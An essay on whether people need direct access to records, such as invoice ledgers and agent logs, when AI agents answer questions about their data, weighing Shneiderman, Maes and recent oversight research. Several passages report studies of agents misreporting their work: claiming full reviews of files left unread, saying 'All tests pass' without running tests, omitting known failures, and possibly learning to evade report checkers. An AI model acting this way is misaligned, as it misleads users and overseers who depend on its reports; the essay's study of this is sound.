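# Direct access to underlying records when AI agents stand between people and their data

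## Records, agent reports and the layers between them

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in steps, such as searching, running queries and changing files, and then reports the result to its user. Over the past two years, software companies have connected agents to the systems where people keep their accounts, messages and documents. People can now ask an agent what is in those systems without opening them.

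That answer is an *agent report*, the text in which an AI agent tells its user what it did or found. It describes *records*, which are stored entries made when something happened or someone made a decision, such as transactions, messages, measurements or file versions. *Direct access* is a way to read a record without relying on the agent under scrutiny to select, word or fetch it. A business owner who has only the agent's answer does not have direct access, but would if they could also log in to the accounting software.

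### One question about invoices

Suppose the owner of a small design firm asks an agent in early December whether customers have paid November's invoices, and the agent replies that they have paid all but two. That reply is the last step in a chain: a payment, a ledger entry, a query that fetches entries, a screen or table that displays them, perhaps a total, and then the agent's sentence. Information can go missing well before a language model is involved.

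A payment can be incomplete or reversed. PayPal has separate invoice statuses for a payment in progress, a partial refund and a full refund. Another status covers invoices that the seller manually marks as refunded because the refund took place outside PayPal. If a customer pays by bank transfer or cheque, the invoicing service may have no record of the payment until somebody enters it.

The ledger entry is the first record in the chain, and its most important field is the status. *How invoicing works*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists five possible statuses: draft, open, paid, void and uncollectible. An invoice can become "paid" without any successful payment if it belongs to a free trial, if the customer's credit balance covers it, if the amount is below the minimum charge, or if someone at the firm marks it as paid by hand. An invoice for $5,000 stays "open" whether the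 customer has sent $4,900 or nothing. The guide explains that a paid invoice can go back to open when the seller detaches the payment from it, but it also says that "paid" can never change, so an owner or an agent could read the guide and still learn the wrong rule. In May, Stripe (2026) added a field for the amount that the customer paid outside Stripe, which helps if whoever reads the invoice checks that field as well as the status.

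An agent starts making its own choices when it writes a query, which is a request for the records that meet some condition. It has to turn "November's invoices" into a date filter. Stripe's *List all invoices*, a reference page for developers, offers a filter on the creation date, while the payment date is in a separate field. A request for invoices created in November therefore misses an October invoice that fell due in November. By default, Stripe returns ten invoices, newest first, and it never returns more than 100 at a time. Stripe's *How pagination works* gives performance as the reason. If the firm issued 34 invoices in November, the first request returns ten, and the 24 missing ones are the oldest, which have had the most time to become overdue, though the response includes a flag showing that more invoices remain.

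QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting software for small businesses, has different limits. According to Intuit's *Query operations and syntax*, a query covers only one type of record and returns 100 records by default and 1,000 at most. Retrieving invoices and payments therefore takes two queries, and somebody then has to match the results. The choice of date filter can also cause errors, because an invoice dated 28 November but entered on 2 December counts as November by invoice date and December by entry date. Apideck, an integration company, warns developers in its technical notes, *QuickBooks — Accounting API*, that the total in an ordinary list response covers only the current page. Intuit provides a separate query for the full count.

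The most basic mistake can happen without any limits. A query for invoices with the status "paid" returns only paid invoices, so a table full of them looks like evidence that every invoice has been paid.

Next the results go onto a screen or into a table, where their labels can change. For example, when a customer has started paying a one-off invoice but the payment has not yet gone through, Stripe shows the invoice as "Pending" in the list and "Open" on its own page. Two people looking at the same invoice at the same time could therefore disagree in good faith about its status.

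The owner may also get an *aggregate*, which is one figure computed from many records, such as a total, an average or a pass rate. "32 of 34 paid" is an aggregate. It means that 94 percent of the invoices were paid, but if the two unpaid ones were for the largest jobs of the month, the 32 paid invoices could be only half of the money. Stripe's reports treat a voided invoice as zero, so it drops out of the sum owed even though nobody paid it.

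The agent's report comes last. The agent may have based "all but two" on all 34 invoices, with the hand-marked ones checked against the bank, or on only the ten newest. A capable agent should notice the flag and fetch the rest, and nothing in the chain makes an error inevitable. But the wording is the same in both cases, so the owner can't tell from it which invoices the agent used.

An owner who wants to know how the agent reached its answer can look at its *trace*, the step-by-step display of the agent's plan, actions and results that an interface shows to the user. There may also be a *log*, a time-ordered record of a program's actions, written by the software that ran them rather than by the agent. A log kept so that others can check the work later is called an audit trail. The interface may shorten or omit steps in a trace to make it easier to read, whereas a detailed log would contain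 the query itself, with its date filter and its limit. Both describe what the agent did, so to confirm that the customer paid, the owner would need to check the ledger and ultimately the bank statement.

Access to the ledger is "unmediated" only in the sense that it does not pass through the agent whose work the owner is checking. Queries, screens and other people's bookkeeping still shape what the owner finds there, even apart from the objection that no data are ever raw.

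### What people see when they browse

Until recently most people met their records on a screen, and the idea behind many of those screens has a name. Ben Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), tried to explain why a few programs delighted their users while most drew grudging acceptance or outright hostility. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought the popular ones had something in common. They let the user see the objects of interest and act on them, with immediate and reversible results, and this is what *direct manipulation* means. The paper boils it down to four principles:

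- The object of interest stays on display the whole time.
- People act by pointing, moving things or pressing labelled buttons, and do not have to type commands in a special syntax.
- Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is visible at once.
- Beginners can get by with a few commands and learn the rest in layers.

Shneiderman's favourite example was driving. A driver turns the wheel, watches the road move and corrects. The alternative would be to type one command to turn left 30 degrees and another to find out where the car is, which was roughly how people used a lot of office software in 1983. Text editors of the time often showed a single line of a document, which Shneiderman compared to seeing the world "through a narrow cardboard tube". Newer editors showed 24 to 66 lines, so a reader could see each sentence in context. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, displayed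 20 rows and up to nine columns, enough for someone to scan the entries and explore how they were related.

One of the paper's proposals comes close to the invoice problem. Shneiderman sketched an on-screen chequebook register with columns for number, date, payee and amount. The user would browse earlier entries with a joystick, or search the same entries for a payee by typing the name and a question mark. A tick beside an entry would mean that the user had verified it against a monthly report.

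Browsing lets people see things they did not ask about. While scrolling through a ledger to check November's payments, an owner may notice that the firm billed one customer twice, or that a regular client has had no invoice since August. It would be hard to ask about either without already suspecting it. Shneiderman quoted a related ideal from Harold Thimbleby of the University of York, "What you see is what you have got", meaning that the display should give a complete picture of the current state, including any errors. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1986), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, likewise described an interface for statistical work in which no operation is hidden from the user.

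Shneiderman did not test how often people notice such things. His evidence is mostly users' enthusiasm, along with a dissertation by Teresa Roberts which found that people using full-page editors needed about half as much time as people using line editors. He also reported failures. In one series of studies, programmers with a detailed flowchart understood and debugged code no better than programmers who had only the code. Pictures can also mislead, and they take up room, so an experienced user would rather have a plain list of 50 document names than ten icons. Browsing works well for 34 invoices, but with 34,000 even a diligent owner has to start with a search or a total.

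Asking a computer for things in ordinary language was already the rival to direct manipulation when Johnson and Roberts wrote about the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Star, they called natural-language interfaces "inherently indirect" and wondered which way of thinking about computers people would come to prefer.

### How agents reach data without screens

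An agent has little use for icons or scroll bars because it can work through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program can send to another, such as the Stripe and QuickBooks queries above. Every AI application used to need its own custom code for each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, replaces that code with a common format, which the MCP website compares to a USB-C port.

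Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) describes a server and a client. A company such as Intuit runs the MCP server, which offers tools and data, and the AI application contains the MCP client, which connects to the server. In the invoice example, the owner first signs in and gives the application permission to use the account. When the question comes, the model picks a tool for listing invoices and fills in a date range, and the client sends the request. The server runs the query and returns the results as data, which the model reads before writing its reply. None of these steps requires showing a person a page of invoices. Workato's *QuickBooks Online Billing and AR MCP server* has tools for listing invoices by date or customer, looking up one invoice in detail, and creating and sending new ones.

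However, the protocol now has an extension that lets a server draw an interactive display inside the conversation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the extension and reports that the directory for its Claude assistant listed more than 950 MCP servers, which millions of people used every day. It also reports that downloads of the protocol's developer kits had passed 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly.

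Business software companies have a word for functions that run without a screen: "headless". Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, announced a product called Headless 360 on 15 April 2026 and opened with a question from its co-founder Parker Harris: "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" In its answers to common questions, Salesforce describes the browser interface as essentially optional. A month later three more companies, Boomi, SAP and Workday, made similar announcements within one week, which Runtime's *Enterprise software brings out the guillotine* covered together. SAP's Michael Ameling explained that screens for people load "first 10 items, then the next 10", while a language model needs the full set. (Stripe's interface for programs, as it happens, also starts with ten.)

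ServiceNow, whose software runs internal services such as IT support, took the same approach in May. Techzine's *The UI is dead, long live the agent* gives the example of a password reset, which follows identical steps whether a person clicks through the screen or an agent makes the request. These designs have the advantage that the company's controls apply either way.

The closest match to the design firm's question came on 28 July, in Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* (2026). It describes features that let a business owner view, create, change, send and delete invoices from inside either assistant. Intuit wrote of the payroll features: "No more opening a report to answer a basic question." Anthropic's *Claude for small business* offers to follow up overdue invoices on a schedule, so the owner doesn't have to keep track of them.

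By the autumn, software interfaces were starting to be made on demand. Kelly (2026), in *Salesforce wants enterprises to ‘break free of a shared user interface’*, reported on AIforce, a Salesforce product that lets companies build their own interfaces by describing them in ordinary language. Sandle (2026), in *Enterprise software is becoming invisible as AI agents take over the interface*, thought that familiar business applications might become even less visible by 2027. An essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, goes further and treats documents and dashboards as projections of structured data that agents maintain. Its design still includes a way for people to see and approve what changed.

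Most of this evidence comes from vendors. It is good evidence of what they offer and how they want customers to work, but weak evidence of how many customers have stopped opening the software. None of these companies announced that it was getting rid of its screens. Salesforce also acknowledges a drawback in *The Future UI of AI Is All Around You*, pointing out that everyone could see the old interface and that new staff learned from its menus what the software could do. When an agent generates a new view for each person who asks, those features may be harder to find, and so may the shared screens that help a team align around the same information.

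Intuit's help page *How to use the QuickBooks Connector in Claude* advises customers, "If something looks off, verify the data directly in QuickBooks first." That works for an owner who still knows how to use QuickBooks and has some reason to think the answer is wrong.

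## The case for direct access

Intuit advises users to open QuickBooks when an answer looks off, which makes the ledger a fallback. Some researchers think people need much more direct access to their records, and they argued this long before agents could read a ledger.

### Shneiderman against interface agents

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman twice debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, whose group built software agents that learned users' habits and acted on their behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman wanted people to understand what was on the display, predict what the system would do, feel in control and be willing to take responsibility for their actions. He expected responsibility to be the central issue.

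Shneiderman's best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, made for a juvenile justice department. It plotted each person's age against the number of days the department had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many decisions had taken much longer. The chart also showed odd yellow lines, which his team took for a bug. Clicking on the dots in these lines showed that the offenders came from one county, had arrived on the same day and faced the same charge, possession of narcotics. They had come in through drug raids and got their treatment plans at the same time, so people of different ages had waited equally long and their dots lined up. Shneiderman doubted that any programmer could prepare an agent for every pattern that a person might notice at a glance.

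The remark about programming is out of date, since an agent in 2026 could probably find that cluster if someone asked it to look for unusual groups. But the lines were visible even though nobody had asked about drug raids or anything like them. This is only one anecdote, though, and the man who told it was promoting charts.

Shneiderman objected to automation whose results people can't predict, not to automation in general. A computer may compress a saved file and scatter it across the disk, which is fine because the file is still there when the user wants it. But he said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even when it might have helped them.

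Shneiderman used a story about his own camera to show how people can share responsibility for a failure. During the second debate, Maes's colleague Alan Wexelblat took pictures with it, and the autofocus locked onto a poster behind the speakers. When Shneiderman went through the slides, he found that nearly all the photos were useless. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it without knowing how, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving the user too little feedback. He thought talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" hides this shared responsibility because it makes the computer sound like the responsible party. He asked agent builders to show users what was happening so that users could supervise it. Maes thought people would have to delegate more and more, but she agreed that users must be able to "bypass the agent".

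Shneiderman claimed that users with a good overview can answer for their decisions because it gives them "the feeling of being in control." This reasoning is weak, since people can feel in control of a chart that leaves out half the cases. He also urged everyone to run studies with real users doing real tasks, but the excerpts contain no trial comparing charts with agents.

### Seeing into the loop

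Companies and regulators often answer worries about agents by promising a "human in the loop", a person who watches the system and can step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this works only if the person "can independently see into the loop". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

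Advocates of direct access object that present designs limit users to the plans and summaries that the interface displays. These arrive too fast and are too dense to follow, and users often have to approve actions while trying to do their own work. People get tired of this and start approving actions without reviewing them. Checking the final output isn't enough, because agents make errors that don't show there, and some of their reports conceal failures.

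Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the arrangement gets worse with use. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand work to a machine lose the skills they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983. Training could add to the danger if a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next model on it. Tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so the next model would produce more of them, and its users would scrutinise them even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

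This supports direct access only partly. The paper recommends comparing summaries of an agent's trace with the raw logs, but most of its remedies concern the person: planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, having people write down their own view before they see the agent's, rotating shifts, and having people regularly practice the task unaided. To the objection that better tools and logs will solve the problem, the three authors reply that these are necessary but not enough. They would not consider a link to the ledger sufficient if the owner were too tired or out of practice to read it.

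### Four premises

Shneiderman's argument and this newer one both lead to the same practical case, which has four premises:

1. Agents' reports leave things out.
2. Some of what they leave out matters.
3. People who can reach the record will catch some of it.
4. No other check does so as well.

Reports leave things out almost by definition, since a sentence about 34 invoices can't include every detail of them. This supports the case for direct access only if readers can't tell that something is missing, as when a report says "all but two" but the agent checked only the ten newest invoices. To establish how often this happens, someone would have to compare many reports with the underlying records, count the undisclosed omissions, and repeat the comparison as agents improve.

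A reasonable test of whether an omission matters is whether the missing fact would have changed the reader's decision. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a borderline case from a computational biology lab that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the lab's tolerance. The researchers would have accepted it if they had not reviewed how the agent calculated it. The error made no difference to someone who only wanted that number, but anyone who planned to use the same procedure on the next batch of flies needed to know about it.

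The premise that people will catch some of this depends on more than access to the records. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Opening the ledger to the owner helps only with knowledge, and even that may come slowly. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east, producing a raw log of 7,230 words. A ledger is easier to read than that, but the premise still needs evidence that ordinary users open their records, understand them and notice what is wrong.

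The last premise is the most ambitious because it covers every alternative. Accounting software can match invoices to bank payments automatically, an accountant can audit the books, and developers can restrict what an agent is able to do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes the last approach seriously, on the grounds that continuous review would defeat the purpose of handing work to an agent, and cites a consensus paper that calls for guardrails set before deployment. To support the premise as stated, researchers would have to compare all of these checks at similar cost. For most purposes, it would be enough to show that people with access catch some things the other checks miss. Matching software and accountants have to read the records too, so those checks also require someone or something, though not necessarily the user, to have access that bypasses the agent.

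The benefit can shrink quickly. As an invented example, suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports in a year, 200 of them have a silent gap, and the gap matters in 20. An owner who opened the ledger for every report might catch ten of those 20, but bank matching might already catch eight of the ten. Few owners would spend 83 hours a year, at five minutes a report, to catch two more. But an owner could open the ledger only when a large sum was at stake, and might get most of the value for a small part of the effort.

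### Contesting a decision

Two further arguments would hold even if agents rarely made mistakes. The first concerns people subject to a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving these people information they can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision, and adds that the information must be compelling evidence.

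An explanation of a decision usually doesn't give people enough information to check it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts relative to her income. She still can't check whether the lender had her details right or how it treated similar applicants. Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions, of which 120 had reached an outcome. People who got at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who got none succeeded in one of 11.

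Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also contribute. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely to manage that, so "access" here partly measures how strong the case was. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because American law shields platforms from that kind of liability. Stewart's main argument, which doesn't depend on the win rate, is that people deserve a fair chance to present evidence against a decision that harms them.

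Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out which evidence should count when someone contests an algorithmic decision. In a simplified version of their model, a lender approves a loan when its estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay is above a threshold. Common explanation methods show how that estimate changes when the data about her changes. If asking for a larger loan raises the estimate, something is wrong with the lender's model, but the applicant learns only that it errs somewhere near her case. She has much stronger grounds if the data about her is wrong, if the lender ignored evidence that would overturn the decision, or if equally good models disagree about her. To find an error in the data, she needs to see the lender's records. They would also help her find ignored evidence, though they wouldn't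 show her what other models predict.

This research is about systems that score people, not agents that answer their owners' questions, but the argument also applies when the owner acts on the answer. If the agent reports an invoice as unpaid and the firm calls in a debt collector, the agent's answer is no use to the customer, who needs the payment record. The British sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls shown by its accounting software were in a similar but far worse position.

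There is a good case for letting people see the entries about themselves. An applicant may be the only person who knows that the income on file is wrong, and a reviewer usually waits for a complaint. The case for giving people everything else is weaker, because there are sensible alternatives. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for impartial reviewers with "non-derogable access to the record", meaning access that nobody can take away, and a trained reviewer will often read a file better than the person it describes. Stewart also suggests letting people submit changed details to a system to see whether the outcome changes, without revealing how the model works inside.

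### Controlling the only interface

The other argument concerns power. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) examines automated systems that people use to exercise power by "substantially determining what we may know". He expects this power to grow as AI assistants "select, distil, and narrate information for us". During the pandemic, online platforms mostly tried to direct people to reliable health advice, but they still decided what to show and what to leave out. Good intentions can also change when a platform changes owners, as they did at Twitter in 2022. Lazar therefore argues that people who hold such power undermine others' freedom and equality unless they have a good purpose, use the power through proper procedures, and have the authority to hold it.

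Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, apply this to agents that large platform companies control. People can still compare several websites, or arrange a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. If a platform's agent does all their browsing, the company decides what they see and how the agent presents it. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI as part of the self, describes a similar change from search engines, which display many sources, to assistants that return one synthesis. The Open Markets Institute, in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, asks how someone buying an airline ticket could know that the agent found the best deal and didn't take a cut.

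The case for direct access depends largely on whether an agent is the only way to reach the records. Search engines have always ranked and filtered results, so the problem is partly an old one, and the business software companies that now promote agents have kept their screens. But companies control those screens too, so a business owner who leaves Intuit's connector for the QuickBooks website is still looking at what Intuit displays. The argument is therefore for having more than one route to the records, under more than one party's control.

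One alternative, proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, is to give people "agent advocates" that act only for the user, run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and rely on open models. They admit that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that starts out serving users may later stop. They also want regulators to prevent platforms from shutting these agents out, because even a loyal agent is useless if it can't reach the data. A design firm could then ask a second, independent agent about its November invoices, but if the two agents disagreed, the owner would probably want to look at the ledger.

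## The case for relying on agents and summaries

Pattie Maes doubted that most people would have the time or training to manage their information with charts, though she had no objection to charts themselves. Others have since added reasons for not reading the underlying records: detail gets in the way, users can always ask the agent, software can check the agent's claims, and records are no more objective than reports.

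### Too much to read

In her debates with Shneiderman, Maes first described how computers had changed in twenty years. A computer used to have one user, and every file was where that user had put it. By 1997 it gave access to a network that nobody had organised and that other people kept changing. The typical user was no longer a professional, and might be unable to program a video recorder. Maes said that past a certain workload there is "no other solution than to delegate", as professors do with their students.

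She had held this view for some time. In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, she complained that direct manipulation makes people start every task and monitor every event themselves. A year later, she told *Wired* in an interview that she didn't think better interfaces would solve the problem. Elon University, which keeps a collection of old predictions, quotes both the article and the interview.

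One of her group's projects, Kasbah, was a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and hold out until nearly two months had passed. The agent then haggled with other people's agents. Most people probably wouldn't want to read two months of haggling over a CD.

Maes accepted that delegation has drawbacks. In another remark from the Elon University collection, made in 1995, she said that if you give a task to another person or a program, "it will never be done quite the way you want". She half agreed with critics who thought agents would make people stupid. She accepted that someone who never repairs their car won't learn about cars, but she preferred to learn about other things. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would leave the job to a mechanic, and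 she didn't need to know how the mechanic did it.

The comparison works less well for information. A driver finds out fairly soon whether the mechanic fixed the engine, but a business owner who wrongly believes that a customer has paid may not find out for months. Maes largely avoided this problem by limiting her claim to tasks where mistakes, such as recommending the wrong web page, do little harm. She did so because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Her claim therefore doesn't cover tasks like debt collection, where a mistake could send a collector to the wrong customer.

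The amount to read has grown. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, while the median report made four claims about them. At ten seconds an action, a developer could read the median log in about ten minutes. That's manageable once, but few people would do it after every session. Some actions would also take longer to read, since a single edit can be hundreds of lines long.

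Shneiderman dealt with information overload by showing people everything at low resolution and letting them narrow it down. His FilmFinder program drew 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. The user filtered out films that were too long or too old, and when fewer than 25 remained, their titles appeared. Maes replied that this method needs well-organised data, and that nobody could draw the World Wide Web that way. She was probably right about the web, but a ledger has a date, an amount and a name in every row, so it suits Shneiderman's method well.

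People can also check a random sample of records. An owner with 34,000 invoices could open 60. If 5 percent of the invoices contain an error, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one invoice in a thousand is wrong, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The owner would therefore learn whether the books are broadly sound, but would probably miss a single fraudulent invoice.

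When there is too much for a person to read, someone or something else has to do most of the reading, but an agent given that work may not have read it all either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. The agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of the runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 percent of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Runs with such reports were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

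### What most people never look at

Some designers would show people less even when they have time to read more, because detail distracts them from what matters. Salesforce imagines an operations manager whose software picks "the one alert that matters" from many irrelevant ones. Its chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, calls this "ambient intelligence". In *No More UI*, Jakob Nielsen, who has worked on usability for more than forty years, considers a future in which user interfaces shrink to a few notifications or disappear.

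Designers can also point to what users do. Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, wrote that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code hides the model's thinking "since most people don't look at it". But some users replied that they watched the thinking to catch the agent going wrong.

There are good reasons to hide some things. A real warning is easy to miss among 200 trivial ones, and people would learn to scroll past a list of 59 actions above every answer. But how often people look at something is a poor measure of how much they need it. The owner of the design firm might open an invoice's payment history only twice a year, both times because a customer disputes the bill. That screen would rank near the bottom by clicks, which is a reason to take it off the front page but not to remove it. Claude Code's designers did something similar when they hid summaries of the thinking by default but kept a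 setting that brings them back.

Deciding in advance what matters is harder. Salesforce unintentionally illustrates this in its sketch of Kiran, a service manager who oversees a fleet of agents a few years from now. Kiran's screen lists what the agents handled, escalated and flagged for review overnight, and Kiran's job is "to spot what they missed". The flagged items won't include what the agents missed, which may be in a case they marked as handled or a message they never opened. To find it, Kiran would have to read some of the customers' messages.

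Nielsen still wants people to keep ultimate control, with dashboards that show each task's status and cost and let them pause or undo it, and labels that show where information came from. He also thinks that seeing the steps will increase users' confidence more than perfect answers will. He may well be right, which is slightly worrying, because a company could then raise its customers' confidence without making the answers more accurate.

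### Asking instead of reading

Software companies present conversation with an agent as a replacement for opening the application. In Salesforce's account, a manager approves an expense report from a chat window, and an analyst puts sales figures into a presentation without logging in to the dashboard that stores them. If the manager doubts a claim, asking the agent which receipts it checked is quicker than searching for them. People who know what they want could get better access this way than by looking through files themselves.

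*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents correctly answered about 94 percent of detailed questions about their own work. Challenging an agent can also lead it to correct a mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added four items to a to-do list and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent recounted and corrected the total to 10. The researchers selected cases in which an agent admitted its mistake, so these cases can't show how often agents do.

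That user asked because the number looked odd. Often nothing looks odd, and Xu and colleagues object that "a supervisor cannot investigate a failure they were never told occurred". One of their agents, working on Django, a framework for building websites, noticed that on some sites, a person who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error when the site should have logged them out. Its progress reports didn't mention this. A supervisor could have asked what happens on a customer's phone after a password change on a laptop, but would have needed to suspect the problem already.

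The 94 percent figure has the same limitation. A language model wrote the questions from facts it had extracted from the full record of the agent's work, so the figure measures how well agents answer a questioner who has, in effect, already read the record.

Asking an agent a general question, such as "Did anything go wrong?", probably helps and takes almost no effort, but the agent still has to decide what is worth mentioning, just as it does when it writes a report. Every session in the study ended with an instruction to assess the remaining risk, and even after that the reports left out much of what the questions covered.

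The agent may also be able to answer questions about its work for only a limited time. Xu and colleagues put their questions to copies of the original sessions, with the history intact. But Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that resumes a task in a new session depends on records of the earlier work, and may never recheck a false claim in an old report. If the design firm's owner asks in March why a customer got no reminder in November, the agent may consult only its own November report.

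### Letting software do the checking

No person is going to check every sentence in every agent report, but a program could. Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft built one called FaithDetector. It takes a coding agent's report and the record of the work that preceded it, and picks out the claims it can check. It then compares each claim with the record and returns a verdict with the supporting evidence.

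In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, which a developer skimming the report could easily have missed. In a test on real reports, it caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims. It can also be too strict. When an agent wrote that installing some packages had created a particular file, as that command normally does, FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards.

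The best argument for leaving the records to machines is probably that matching claims against logs is tedious work that people do badly, while a program can check the thousandth report the same way as the first. However, it is hard to know whether the program checks them well.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ran into this problem in their own study. They used a small Claude model to help decide whether each claim in a report had support in the log. They then judged a sample of 99 claims by hand without looking at the model's verdicts. The model had found support for 67 percent of the claims, but the hand check found it for only 36 percent. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model found support and the human reader did not. In one session from the sample, the agent had reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests.

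The two researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. That model dates from October 2025, and FaithDetector uses the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, so current checkers may not be as lenient. But the researchers discovered the leniency only because a person read the logs. Someone has to do this for each new checker, perhaps on 99 claims rather than all 20,000, and they need direct access to the logs to do it.

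Yang and colleagues caution that the human annotations they scored FaithDetector against may share some of its errors. They want FaithDetector to support human review, with a person deciding whether to deploy the software. They also warn that agents trained with an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Training agents this way is tempting for developers because a detector that works well would be useful for training.

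A checker is also limited to the records it has, so one with only the agent's log couldn't tell whether a customer's money had arrived.

### No data are raw

The replies so far all treat the record as firmer than the agent's report, and some historians, media scholars and statisticians would ask why. In their introduction to the essay collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argue that data are always already "cooked". Before anyone can collect data, somebody has to decide what will count as data, and that decision is an interpretation. They compare this to early photography, which impressed people because light seemed to make the picture without an artist, even though a photographer still chose where to stand and what to leave out of the frame.

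Barrowman (2018), in *Why Data Is Never Raw*, gives the example of a factory that wants to know how loud its workshop is. A sound meter converts changes in air pressure into estimates of loudness, adjusted for human hearing. It may filter out a crash or a car horn, and it averages the rest over time. The operator downloads these averages and calls them raw data. The manager then gets a summary from the operator and may treat that as raw data too. Barrowman also mentions the social scientist Rob Kitchin's suggestion that *capta*, Latin for "taken", would be a more accurate term than "data", which comes from the Latin for "given".

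A ledger already reflects people's choices. Somebody chose the five invoice statuses, and somebody at the firm can mark an invoice as paid by hand. A defender of agents could say that the agent's report is just another layer of processing, possibly a more careful one than the bookkeeper's.

None of these writers was defending AI agents, and none argues that all records are equally good for checking a claim, as the defence requires. That doesn't follow even if people select and shape every record. Gitelman and Jackson say explicitly that they don't consider objectivity bad or mythical. Barrowman calls the idea of raw data useful, though sometimes misleading, and quotes the rest of Bowker's remark, that "data should be cooked with care", which implies that some ways of cooking data are better than others.

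Checking an agent requires a record that is independent of it, though the record can be imperfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the log because the agent doesn't compose it. A messy ledger can also serve as a check. If the agent overlooked an unpaid invoice, the owner can find it in the ledger, even if other entries are wrong. But if a bookkeeper wrongly marked the invoice as paid, the agent will repeat the mistake and the ledger will appear to confirm it, so the owner will need the bank statement.

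Agents can destroy this independence. Intuit's features let an assistant read, create, change and delete invoices. An agent that wrongly marks an invoice as paid, and then reports that the customer has paid, has produced both the claim and the evidence for it. To check the claim, the owner would need a record that the agent could not change. As agents take over more bookkeeping, the ledger will become a weaker check on them, and it will matter more who made each entry. Barrowman wants readers of data to know why and how it was collected and what happened to it afterwards. A one-sentence answer from an agent usually leaves all of that out, so the claim that data is never raw is, if anything, a reason to check the records behind the summary.

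### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than the title of the 1997 debate suggests. Shneiderman accepted automation that people could predict. He teased Maes that he couldn't find any agents on Firefly, the recommendation website from the company she had co-founded, only what he called a lovely direct manipulation interface. Maes answered that the most successful agents were nearly invisible, and she suggested adding one to his film chart to highlight areas a particular user might like.

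Neither of them wanted to lock people out of their records, and the newer writers don't either. What remains in dispute is how much people lose when they could look at a record and don't. That depends on five questions:

- **What do agents' reports leave out?** If they omit only routine steps, reading the record is mostly a waste of time. If they omit failures and unread files, users can't tell which reports to doubt.
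- **What do aggregates hide?** Totals and averages are the oldest answer to overload, and people relied on them long before there were agents. The question is how often one figure conceals something that would have changed a decision.
- **Do people who only supervise still notice faults?** Maes was content to forget how cars work. An owner who forgets how the accounts work may not recognise a wrong answer.
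- **Do people use direct access when they have it, and does it help?** Designers say that most people don't look. Even those who do may not understand what they find.
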